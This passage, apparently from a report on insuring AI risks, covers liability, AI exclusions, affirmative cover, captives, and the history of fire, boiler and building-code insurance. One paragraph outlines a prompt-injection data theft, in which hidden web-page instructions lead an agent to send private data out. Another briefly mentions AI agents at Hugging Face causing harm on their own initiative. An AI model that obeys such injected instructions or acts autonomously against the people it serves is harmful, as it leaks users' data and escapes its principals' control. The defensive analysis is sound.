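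Courts can divide responsibility between the developer and the user. The European directive lets a court reduce an award when the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party also contributed. Even when harm was foreseeable, liability also requires that the model's answer affected the outcome. If a criminal would have found the same information in a library, the answer made no difference, however careless the developer was to allow it. Rerunning the model can show that it gives dangerous answers, but not what a particular person would have done without one.

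At Hugging Face, no outsider gave the agents the idea, so OpenAI might try to argue that the agents themselves were the intervening cause, just as an employer sometimes escapes liability for an employee's private crime. A California law in force since January 2026 rules out that defense by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute foreseeability and causation, and argue that other people or companies were at fault.

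## Deciding which AI losses a policy covers

If a company loses a lawsuit over an AI failure, whether its insurer pays depends on the policy. Most business policies use wording that predates generative AI. An insurer can leave that wording alone, which gives customers "silent" cover for any AI losses the old terms include. It can also add an exclusion, which removes AI losses from the policy, or sell affirmative cover, which names AI losses and charges for them.

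### How the wording affects care

In the worked example, a developer pays for the $1m of testing only if it has more than about $33m at stake. Suppose the well-funded developer has a general liability policy with a $100m limit and a premium that takes no account of AI. If it is certain the policy covers the $100m accident, it skips the testing. If it thinks there is an even chance that the insurer will refuse to pay, it has $50m at stake on average, so it pays for the testing. It skips the testing only when it is more than about two-thirds sure of cover. Doubt about silent cover therefore keeps some companies careful, but it also leads to a dispute over every large claim.

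Insurers can't reward care under silent cover, because they know so little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025. It found that insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI, and that "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting", according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

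If a developer can pay the full $100m in damages, an exclusion for AI losses removes the moral hazard entirely, because the developer bears the whole loss itself and so buys the testing. A developer with only $20m skips the testing with or without the exclusion, and the exclusion leaves its victims with no insurer to pay the other $80m. Some insurers instead cover AI losses up to a sub-limit, a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. With a $10m sub-limit, the well-funded developer would still bear $90m of the loss and would still test.

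Affirmative cover can lead both developers to take care if the premium depends on the testing. With a flat premium, however, the well-funded developer takes less care than it would if the policy excluded AI losses.

CSIS argues that for many American businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, and that insurers are now regulating AI by withdrawing coverage. That may hurt AI adoption, the paper's main focus. Judging by the arithmetic, the loss of coverage seems to be a safety concern mainly when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

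### The exclusions insurers have filed

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers base their policies. Those policies cover bodily injury and property damage, and separately "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Since January 2026, ISO has offered insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) outlines them using Verisk's description. Form CG 40 47 excludes all three kinds of harm when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work.

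Some insurers wrote broader clauses. W.R. Berkley's bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, checked 26 insurance products and exclusions against 55 ways AI can cause a loss, from invented facts to deepfake fraud. They judged that one Berkley exclusion, for directors' and professional liability policies, removes cover for 39 of the 55. They counted only three for the ISO forms because they included only what the published wording directly captures, but they expect the forms to exclude many more in practice.

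According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Tokio Marine. CSIS also cites an April report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG obtained approval and has said it has no current plans to use it. In July, a lawyer who handles coverage disputes told Jergler that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do. In September, most insurers were still silent on AI and the market had no clear standard, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). By December, the silence was ending, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). None of these sources counts the policies that contain an exclusion.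 The filings also miss much of the specialist "surplus lines" market, where insurers generally don't need approval for their wording. The most likely situation in late 2026 is that most policies are still silent on AI and many insurers are free to change that at the next renewal.

One widely reproduced table makes insurers' retreat from AI risk look more complete than it is. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, adapted it from work by the broker Aon. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a company needs only one of its policies to cover each loss, and some policies, such as employment cover, were never expected to pay for fire damage. The table also lists cover for bodily injury and property damage from AI defects as still available under general and product liability policies.

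Insurers went through a similar change with cyberattacks. In 2017, the NotPetya malware caused losses under policies written without hacking in mind, and Lloyd's then required its insurers to state in their property policies whether they covered cyber losses. A regulator could require the same for AI, which would remove the uncertainty while leaving each insurer free to cover AI losses or exclude them.

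### One claim under an AI exclusion

Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system that approves a whole run of defective goods. Suppose the goods are electric heaters with bad wiring. One burns down a house, the owner sues the manufacturer for $2m, and the manufacturer's policy contains CG 40 47.

The insurer would argue that the heater would never have left the factory if the AI system had worked, so the damage arose out of AI. American courts often read "arising out of" loosely enough to accept that. The manufacturer would reply that the fire was caused by bad wiring, which the AI system only failed to detect. It would add that courts generally read exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that they apply. Either side could win, depending partly on the state.

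They would also argue over whether the system is generative AI. Lyons summarises ISO's definition as covering machine-learning systems that are trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" might count as a response. If it doesn't, the manufacturer has cover, but it might lose that cover by switching to a general-purpose model that does the same inspection and can also generate text. The exclusion would then depend on a capability that doesn't affect the risk of house fires.

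The insurer would have an easier case under Berkley's wording. CSIS points out that the insurer can invoke the exclusion if a claimant merely alleges, however weakly, that AI was involved. The homeowner wants a defendant with insurance, so a shrewd lawyer would sue over the wiring and leave AI out of the complaint. If many lawyers did this, court records would understate how often AI systems contribute to accidents, and insurers would have less to learn from.

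A broad exclusion for AI losses can make products more dangerous. Suppose fires from faults missed by human inspectors would lead to $500,000 of claims a year, and fires from faults missed by an AI system to only $100,000. The two cost the same to run. If the manufacturer's insurer covers the human inspectors' mistakes but not the system's, and the premium stays the same, the manufacturer saves $100,000 a year by going back to human inspectors, even though claims rise fivefold. An insurer that wanted fewer fires would instead exclude losses from unreliable inspection, whether by people or by AI.

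### Policies that name AI

Insurers hesitate to cover AI expressly because they don't know what a typical claim costs. CSIS illustrates the problem with losses ranging from C$812, which Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's bad advice, to $1.5bn, which Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement over pirated books. The list also includes $25m that fraudsters took from the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake video. The Arup loss came from fraud and the Anthropic settlement from piracy, so CSIS is wrong to attribute the whole range to AI systems that confidently generate false content. Insurers don't need one average for all of these losses. They can pick one kind and study it, and the affirmative market has largely developed that way.

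Munich Re has sold the oldest of these policies, aiSure, since 2018. The policyholder sells an AI system and guarantees its performance to customers. Suppose it guarantees that the system will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, but after a year the system catches only 85% because fraudsters have changed their methods. The seller compensates its customers as promised, and Munich Re reimburses the seller. Both sides can measure whether the system has missed its target, which avoids most of the argument in the heater case. The policy covers the guarantee but not open-ended liability to everyone the system might hurt.

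Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, sell liability policies for failures of AI models and agents. Armilla started in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25m in January 2026. It also sells a warranty that AI vendors can use to reassure business customers. AIUC offers up to $50m and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. Testudo, which began underwriting in January 2026, focuses on medium-sized companies.

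All three are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies on behalf of the insurers who pay the claims. Their reputations are at stake, but most of the capital at risk belongs to others. Unless insurers make commissions depend on claims, these firms gain more from selling a policy than from preventing an accident.

Several other products have followed:

- Coalition announced cover in December 2025 for the cost of responding to a deepfake. Whether the victim also recovers money it sent to the fraudster depends on its crime policy.
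- Apollo, a Lloyd's insurer, covers autonomous systems, and in March 2026 the broker Marsh announced an autonomous-vehicle programme with it for Uber.
- HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026.
- CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

Leung and colleagues found 461 combinations of a threat and a product on which insurers had taken a visible position, and coded 53% of them as affirmative cover, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded. These figures overstate how much cover the market offers. Insurers seldom publish their contracts, so the researchers counted a threat as covered if the marketing named it, and they call the result an upper bound. The count also gives a startup's policy the same weight as a standard form that insurers use across the country.

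They found no policy that expressly covers losses from employees using AI tools without permission, or from a company lying about what its AI can do. They also found none that protects insurers if one model fails at thousands of customers at once.

The policies may also fail to distinguish careful customers from careless ones. It is easy to steal data from an AI agent that can read private data, takes in material from outsiders and can send messages out. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them and sends the data. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this attack. Many of the policies cover leaks of sensitive data, but Leung and colleagues saw no sign that insurers price this combination of abilities directly. If they don't, affirmative cover has recreated the flat premium, and a deployer that removes one of the abilities pays the same as one that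 keeps all three.

Low policy limits are another reason to expect modest scrutiny. Trout says insurers start to give a policy special attention at $100m, twice AIUC's $50m limit. Demand might justify larger policies in time. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% said they needed AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But for a company that now pays $100,000 a year, 10% is $10,000, which would cover the expected claims on a $10m limit only if the chance of a total loss were no more than one in a thousand.

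### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. The figure is over a year old and may have changed. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said at the time that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that supply AI models. CSIS considers the shortage severe because the largest companies can buy billions of dollars of cover for established risks such as property damage.

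Anthropic warned in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic incident, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). One insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic tried to buy more cover and failed, because companies list almost anything that could go wrong in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. But it is consistent with what Aon, which makes its money by finding cover, had said a year earlier.

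*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, and the $1.5bn copyright settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. The settlement is five times the cover that OpenAI reportedly held. Incomplete insurance probably helped deterrence here, because Anthropic chose to use the books at issue and full insurance would have weakened its reason to choose differently next time.

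An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses, and an uncapped indemnity sets no limit on the amount. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google indemnify their business customers against intellectual property claims. For most other harms, including injury and death, developers typically limit what they owe a customer to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. If Anthropic's uncapped promises follow that pattern, its contracts expose it most to copyright claims and least to claims for physical harm. People who are not its customers can still sue it for their full losses, but to the extent that contracts shape a developer's priorities, these would give it more reason to check for copied text than for dangerous advice.

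### Self-insurance and captives

A company self-insures when it pays for losses from its own funds. It can do this informally or through a captive, an insurance company it owns. The company provides the captive with capital and premiums, and the captive pays the claims. A captive can also buy reinsurance, which may shift part of the risk to outside insurers. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored the idea, according to CSIS.

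A captive barely changes its owner's incentives. If the well-funded developer put $100m into one and the accident happened, it would lose the $100m just as it would without the captive, so it would still buy the testing. A captive does set money aside, which protects victims if the developer later runs into financial trouble. But a developer with only $20m can put no more than $20m into a captive, so it remains judgment-proof.

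A captive also provides little outside scrutiny. Its managers work for the company whose safety they would have to question, and it has no other policyholders to compare that company with. If the captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurer has its own money at stake and could insist on an inspection. A law that required developers to insure would therefore need to specify how much of the risk a captive must pass on to reinsurers.

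### Whether a premium could influence a large developer

Anthropic had $131bn on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9bn in the first half of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company that rich gains little from insuring a $300m risk. Insurers have to charge more than they expect to pay in claims, to cover their expenses and profit, so the company would save money over the years by paying its own claims.

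The company might still buy insurance because customers ask for proof of it, or because it wants an insurer's experience in handling claims. Its directors also want insurance because shareholders can sue them individually, and few people would join a board without that protection. However, directors' and officers' cover mainly concerns losses to investors, so an insurer trying to avoid shareholder lawsuits may care more about what the company tells the market than about how it tests its models.

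A premium on the scale of today's policies would hardly matter to a company of Anthropic's size. Suppose an insurer charged Anthropic 5% of the limit for $300m of cover, or $15m a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter at $16.8bn, so it takes in $15m about every two hours. If delaying a new model by a week cost Anthropic just 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $13m. The insurer would have to waive nearly the whole premium to make the delay worthwhile.

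A $20bn policy would be at Trout's rough ceiling for commercial cover. If better testing halved the yearly chance of a loss that large, from 1% to 0.5%, expected claims would fall by $100m a year, and the insurer could offer a discount of that size. That would pay for a lot of testing, but it is only about half a day's revenue for a large developer. Discounts could therefore persuade such a developer to hire more testers and buy more computing for them, but persuading it to postpone a release for months would take a much larger discount.

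An insurer can influence a company more by refusing cover than by changing its price, if the company can't operate without insurance. In 2012, CSIS notes, the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require such insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted, although Europe had also stopped buying the oil. AI developers face no comparable requirement. Large customers could insist that developers carry substantial insurance. But CSIS reports that these customers routinely accept liability terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models.

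## Setting safety conditions: what fire and building insurers did

Insurers usually try milder measures before they refuse cover. Nineteenth-century fire insurers developed a routine that many property insurers still follow. They inspect a building, recommend changes and return to check whether the owner has made them. Then they cut the premium, raise it or drop the customer.

Suppose a mill worth $100,000 has a 2% chance of burning down each year, so its insurer expects to pay $2,000 a year. An inspector recommends sprinklers that would cost the owner $600 a year and cut the expected loss to $500. If the insurer lowers the premium by the full $1,500, the owner installs the sprinklers and saves $900 a year. The inspector still has to come back to check that the water is on, because without it the sprinklers do nothing and the insurer is charging $500 for a $2,000 risk. The insurer can also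 refuse to cover owners who promise repairs and never make them.

### Mill owners who insured each other

Zachariah Allen owned a textile mill in Rhode Island at a time when mills often burned. He built it of stone, with heavy fire doors, a fire pump and a thick wall around the room that held the most flammable fibres, according to Small State Big History, a website about the state's past. His insurer still refused to charge him less. Hagley, a museum and library of business history, adds that in 1835 rates were rising for all mill owners, whatever their losses or precautions. Allen responded by founding an insurance company with other mill owners.

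Some other American insurers before the Civil War were less rigid and gave discounts for night watchmen and good firefighting equipment, according to the magazine Financial History (2011). Allen built a company whose main business was preventing fires, but he did not invent the safety discount.

That company was a mutual, and its successor is now called FM. According to FM's *Our history*, it insured only factories it considered good risks and returned unspent premiums to its members. The refunds gave members a reason to want fires prevented in each other's mills, but only a weak reason to prevent them in their own. Suppose 50 members each pay $1,000, and fires and expenses use half the money, so each gets $500 back. If one member's carelessness causes another $20,000 fire, every refund falls by $400, including his. He bears 2% of the insured loss and the other 49 members bear the rest. They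 therefore needed the power to inspect his mill and expel him.

The company inspected each plant every year and had the available fire protection installed, according to the Insurance Hall of Fame's *Zachariah Allen*. Its executives made the first inspections themselves and later hired engineers, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. The mutuals opened a laboratory in 1886 because of what the inspectors had learned about the causes of fires, and tested sprinklers and other equipment there.

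Henry Parmelee, a piano manufacturer in Connecticut, patented the first practical automatic sprinkler in 1874 to protect his own factory. Heat melts a soldered joint, which releases water above the flames. The mutuals promoted the device to their members, and because they insured many mills, they could see how well it worked.

FM credits its methods with a dramatic fall in losses, but some of that must come from choosing safer factories. If careless mills have a 2% chance of fire each year and careful ones 0.5%, a mutual that admits only careful mills will have a quarter as many fires per member as one that admits only careless mills, even if it prevents none. Its competitors' behavior is better evidence. A group of shareholder-owned insurers set up their own engineering service for well-protected factories and pursued the same customers, according to Fire Engineering's *Fire Loss Management*.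 Abraham and Schwarcz objected that rivals will undercut an insurer that spends money on prevention, but these rivals copied the spending. However, both groups wanted the best factories, and neither did much for owners whose mills were too dangerous to accept.

### Boilers

A steam boiler explodes when the pressure exceeds what its metal can withstand, often because the metal has corroded or a valve has stuck. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The next year, businessmen and engineers founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in Connecticut. It now also sells AI liability cover, under the name HSB.

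Hartford Steam Boiler sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors climbed into empty boilers to look for cracks and corrosion, tapped the plates with a hammer to find weak spots, and tested the safety valve that lets steam out before the pressure gets too high. An owner who ignored the inspector's report could lose the policy. For much of its history the company spent more on inspections than on claims. That makes sense for a hazard that gives visible warnings, costs little to check and does enormous damage if left unchecked.

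Public law also contributed. Congress had required inspections of steamboat boilers since 1838. After a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote compulsory rules for boilers on land. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code a decade later, and other states adopted it. Better steel and welding also made boilers stronger, so insurers deserve only part of the credit for the decline in explosions. But many states let insurers' engineers carry out the required inspections, so they don't have to train their own inspectors.

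### Testing products instead of buildings

Insurers could inspect a mill once a year, but they could not inspect every electric lamp and switch in every house. In 1893 they sent William Merrill, an electrical inspector, to check the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The following year he opened a testing laboratory in the city with their backing, and it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

UL moved the inspection from the building to the product. A manufacturer submits a sample, and engineers test it against a written standard. If it passes, the manufacturer may put UL's mark on the product. UL's staff then visit the factory periodically to check that the product hasn't changed. An insurer or shopkeeper only has to look for the mark.

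A safe switch can still start a fire if an electrician wires it badly. In the 1890s American electricians faced several conflicting sets of wiring rules, some written by insurers. Insurers, electrical companies and engineers agreed on a single National Electrical Code in 1897. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers had helped found in 1896, took charge of the code in 1911 and still revises it every three years. The code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, as nearly all have.

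Trout and colleagues explain that no general law requires products to meet UL's standards, but the code requires some of them to be certified by UL or a similar organisation. So a condition that insurers once set for their own customers now protects people who have no insurance.

Their best modern example is the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects sparking in a damaged wire. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard in 1996, and the electrical code required the device from 1999. Engineers at the federal consumer safety agency estimated that it could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Home fires involving an electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The device can't explain the whole fall, because the code applies mainly to new wiring and home fires with other causes also became rarer. By the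 1990s, manufacturers' fees rather than insurers' money paid for UL's work, so the example is better evidence for private standards than for insurance.

This change of funding matters to anyone who wants to copy UL. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who had to pay when it was wrong. He thinks manufacturers can safely pay for the tests today because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want strict testing. This can't be the full explanation, since a faulty heater can also burn down the house next door. Trout and colleagues add that retailers and wholesale buyers look for the UL mark, and that courts and regulators refer to UL's standards. A manufacturer would gain little from a lenient test that these buyers and courts no longer trusted.

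### Grading whole towns

Even the safest mill in a city can burn down if a fire starts next door and the hydrants are dry. Yet many fire insurers took little interest in prevention before 1904. They didn't mind high losses as long as they could raise premiums in proportion, the sociologist Marc Schneiberg told the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. An insurer that keeps 10% of premiums as profit earns $1m on $10m of premiums, but only $500,000 if prevention halves both losses and premiums. Critics complained that insurers made cities more dangerous by charging the owners of safe and unsafe buildings the same rates.

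Insurers cared more about fires large enough to ruin them. Catastrophic fires had bankrupted waves of American insurers, according to Baranoff's *Shaped by Risk*. In February 1904 a fire in Baltimore destroyed 1,526 buildings across 140 acres. The insurers' association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, then began sending engineers to inspect cities and grade their fire defences. Many cities improved their fire services in response, and insurers have used the grades in underwriting and pricing since 1909, according to ISO's *Origins of Public Protection Grading*. The engineers kept to a published schedule and stayed out of city politics, a former grader recalled in FireRescue1's *Remembering the legacy of the National Board of Fire Underwriters*.

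ISO, which also drafts the AI exclusions, now runs the system. Its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule gives a town up to 50 points for its fire department, 40 for its water supply, 10 for how it handles emergency calls, and 5.5 extra for prevention work such as fire-safety education. ISO turns the score into a class from 1, the best, to 10. Many insurers use the class when they price insurance for a building in that town.

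Suppose a town has 10,000 houses, and moving up a fire-protection class would save each owner $50 a year in premiums. The town could spend just under $500,000 a year on a new fire station and its residents would still save money overall, before counting any lives saved. No single homeowner would pay for a fire engine to save $50, so the grade leads to better fire protection only if the town council acts on it and insurers pass on the savings.

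Insurers could also penalize a whole city. In Rochester, New York, they could impose a temporary surcharge, often 25% or 33%, on every property owner if the city had too many fires or a weak building code. They could do this because they set rates together, as a cartel. If they had competed on price, one of them would have dropped the surcharge and taken the others' customers. The states responded to the cartel by regulating insurance rates.

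A second ISO schedule grades how well towns adopt and enforce building codes, using more than 1,200 pieces of information about each town. ISO introduced it after Hurricane Andrew devastated south Florida in 1992. The storm revealed that building practices and code enforcement there had been getting worse for 20 years, according to The Regulatory Review's *Building for Disaster*. Insurers had covered Florida's houses throughout, so they either missed the decline or did too little about it.

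### Whether stronger building codes cut losses

Florida replaced its varied local building rules with a strict statewide code, which was fully in force from 2001. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used ten years of insurance claims to compare houses built before and after the change. Seven hurricanes struck the state in that period. They estimate the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72% and saved about $6 for every extra dollar builders spent. In The Regulatory Review, they report that this ratio ranged from about $3 to $8, depending on which losses they counted.

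Age may explain some of this result, because houses built after 2001 were also newer and roofs weaken over time. The researchers had no similar state without a new code for comparison. However, *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017) used ISO's grades to compare places within Florida, and found that good local enforcement reduced losses by a further 15–25%. The insurers' grade therefore seems to measure something that affects losses, although this doesn't prove that towns enforce their codes because of the grade.

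The strongest evidence on building codes comes from wildfires. California tightened its rules for roofs in the 1990s, after a fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people, and in 2008 added rules for walls, vents, windows and decks. Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, collected records of 55,408 houses in the path of 112 wildfires in five western states. They compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire. Where the codes applied, a house built in 2008 or later was 16 percentage points less likely to be destroyed than one built in 1990, a reduction of about 40%.

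Age alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the improvement began when the rules changed, and newer houses did hardly any better in places without such rules. The codes also protected neighbouring houses. A house was about 2.5 percentage points less likely to burn down if a house less than ten metres away met the code.

Legislators, not insurers, wrote these rules. If premiums had given builders enough reason to use fire-resistant materials, newer houses should also have survived more often in places without a code. Baylis and Boomhower had few houses from such places, so they could have missed a small effect. The published version, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2026), lists problems in insurance markets among the reasons owners invest too little in protection. One problem is that checking each house costs money, so premiums may not reflect what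 the owner has done to protect it.

One insurer reportedly won't cover a house in a high-risk area if the house next door has a wooden roof. That protects the insurer, but the owner can't replace the neighbor's roof, whereas a building code can require both owners to act.

### FORTIFIED houses in a hurricane

FORTIFIED is a voluntary building standard from the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety, a research organisation that insurers fund. Its lowest level, Roof, requires stronger nails, better protected edges and a sealed layer that keeps water out if the shingles blow off. The highest, Gold, also requires stronger doors, windows and walls, and a continuous connection from the roof through the walls to the foundations. A trained evaluator inspects the work, and the institute checks the evaluator's evidence before it certifies the house.

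Private insurers largely stopped selling wind cover in southern Alabama from 2004, according to Scientific American's *Hurricane-Resistant Building Code Helped Protect Alabama from Sally’s Winds*. The state later adopted the standard, then required insurers to take 20% to 50% off the wind part of the premium for certified houses. It also gave homeowners grants of up to $10,000 for a new roof, paid for from taxes and fees on insurers. By 2025 Alabama had more than 53,000 FORTIFIED houses, of which the grants had paid for 8,700.

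After Hurricane Sally struck in September 2020, the Alabama Department of Insurance ordered insurers to hand over their records and published the results with the University of Alabama. *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025) covers 40,195 policies. In the most careful comparison, the researchers matched each certified house to the nearest conventional house within a quarter of a mile and excluded claims for damage from fallen trees, which the standard isn't meant to prevent. They did the same for houses in towns whose codes had nearly identical requirements but were enforced by ordinary municipal inspectors.

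| Type of house | Matched pairs | Reduction in number of claims | Reduction in average claim, as a share of house value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTIFIED Roof | 1,558 | 73% | 15% |
| Equivalent town code for roofs | 6,411 | 34% | −19% (claims were larger) |
| FORTIFIED Gold | 5,150 | 76% | 24% |
| Equivalent town code for whole houses | 460 | 66% | 44% |

These are large effects, but the study didn't adjust for the age of the roof. Conventional houses probably had older roofs, which would exaggerate the benefit of FORTIFIED. Owners who seek certification may also maintain their houses better. With claims for fallen trees included (46% of all claims), and without matching neighbours, FORTIFIED Roof houses had 56% fewer claims than conventional ones. The study also covered only one Category 2 hurricane, so we can't tell from it how the houses would do in a stronger storm.

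The gap between certified roofs and those built to an equivalent town code is more interesting for insurance, because the main known difference was who inspected them. Roof age distorts this comparison less, since most of the towns adopted their codes in 2012 or later and both groups had fairly new roofs. The department thinks FORTIFIED's evaluators made the difference, which is plausible because a municipal inspector may arrive after shingles have covered the nails. But whole houses built to the equivalent town code did about as well as FORTIFIED Gold houses. Independent inspection may therefore matter most for work that is hard to see afterwards, or some towns may have had better inspectors.

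The study also indicates when a discount is large enough to change what people build. Owners of FORTIFIED Roof houses paid about $330 a year less in premiums than their matched neighbours. Replacing a roof under the grant programme costs about $13,000, so an owner would need 39 years to recover the cost from the premium saving alone. With the maximum grant, the owner would recover the remaining $3,000 in nine years. An owner whose roof already needs replacing gets a better deal, because the saving only has to cover the extra cost of the stronger roof.

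Building a new house to the Gold level adds between 0.5% and 3% to the cost, or $1,500 to $9,000 on a $300,000 house. Owners of Gold houses paid about $960 a year less for insurance than their neighbours, so the saving repays the extra cost in about two to nine years. This type of discount can therefore persuade a builder to improve a design even if it fails to persuade an owner to fix an old house. The extra cost is also falling, because ordinary building codes are getting closer to the FORTIFIED standard and more contractors know how to do the work.

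Insurers funded the research behind FORTIFIED, but the state did more to spread it. Many insurers doubted the laboratory results and offered the discounts only when a law required them to. They could have afforded the discounts, because even with them, insurers paid out 43 cents per dollar of premium on FORTIFIED Roof houses (excluding tree claims) in the year of the hurricane, compared with $1.54 on neighbouring houses.

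### How much credit insurers deserve

Advocates of AI insurance often make stronger claims about this history. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that Benjamin Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis through market incentives rather than regulation. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, for which Trout was then a consultant. The mutual fire insurer that Franklin helped to found in 1752 did encourage safer building. But he had also organised a volunteer fire company 16 years earlier, so any fall in losses could owe as much to firefighting as to premiums.

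The mutual's later history also shows that competition can let homeowners avoid even a sound safety condition. In 1781 the mutual stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them, because trees got in the way of firefighters. Three years later, some of the people who wanted to keep their trees set up a rival insurer that would cover their houses.

Fire services improved greatly in the nineteenth century, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of insurance. In 1852 no American city paid its firefighters, but by 1880 most cities with more than 10,000 people did, according to *The Development of Municipal Fire Departments in the United States* (1979). Steam-powered pumps, telegraph alarms and public water mains arrived in the same period. The role of insurers is clearer in London, where they owned and ran the city's fire brigade until 1866. Barr (2018), drawing on the historian Sara Wermiel,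 credits fireproof buildings to engineers, developers and other businesses as well as insurers.

*Flightless Phoenix* (Norris, 1987), a study of 494 major fires, reports that Canadians in the 1880s bought fire insurance before their towns had effective ways to control fires. Small towns were more dangerous than cities but had less insurance. An insurer's safety conditions don't apply to people without a policy, and in this case those people faced the greatest danger.

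Governments sometimes weaken the price signal. The federal flood insurance programme, which began in 1968, has long charged many owners of older houses less than their expected claims. Some of those houses flood repeatedly, and their owners have less reason to raise them off the ground or move away. California must approve insurers' rates, and for decades it did not let insurers use models of future wildfires to set those rates. In 2023 several large insurers stopped accepting new customers there. An owner whose insurer won't renew the policy learns that the house is dangerous, but not which repairs would persuade the insurer to cover it again.

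Even where insurers are free to set safety conditions, leaving a market may be cheaper. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how insurers protected American cities, and their own profits, by founding laboratories and institutes to study hazards. It also reports that insurers are now raising premiums and declining to renew policies in the parts of the country most exposed to natural disasters. An insurer that leaves a dangerous area reduces its losses at the next renewal, whereas research takes years to do so.

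### What made inspection and pricing work

Insurers did best against hazards that changed slowly. Cotton dust burned in 1880 much as it had in 1840, so a good recommendation remained useful for decades, and the engineers could improve it after each fire. Electrical appliances changed faster, and insurers needed a laboratory and a regularly revised code to keep up, even though the physics of an overheated wire stayed the same.

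Insurers could also check whether the owner had done the work. An inspector can see whether a fire door is there and can test a safety valve in minutes. Nails under a finished roof are harder to check, so FORTIFIED evaluators need evidence gathered before the shingles go on. A precaution that an owner can undo as soon as the inspector leaves, such as keeping a doorway clear, is harder to reward with a year-long discount.

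Fires and boiler explosions happened often enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 boilers and each has a 1% chance of exploding in a year. A device that halves the risk would cut explosions from about 100 a year to about 50, and the insurer would notice within a year. If it covered only 100 boilers, the device would cut explosions from about one a year to one every two years, and the insurer might need decades to be sure it worked.

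Insurers lost their own money when a building they had approved was damaged, which gave them a reason to judge risks accurately. A municipal inspector who passes a bad roof doesn't pay for the damage, and neither does a laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees. But this incentive worked only for losses that insurers could survive. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of them and left many policyholders with only part of what they were owed.

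## Setting safety conditions for AI systems

Cyber insurers have a harder job than fire insurers because hackers keep changing their methods and nobody can judge a computer network's security by walking through it. AI insurers face both problems, which makes cyber insurance their closest precedent.

### What cyber insurers asked of their customers

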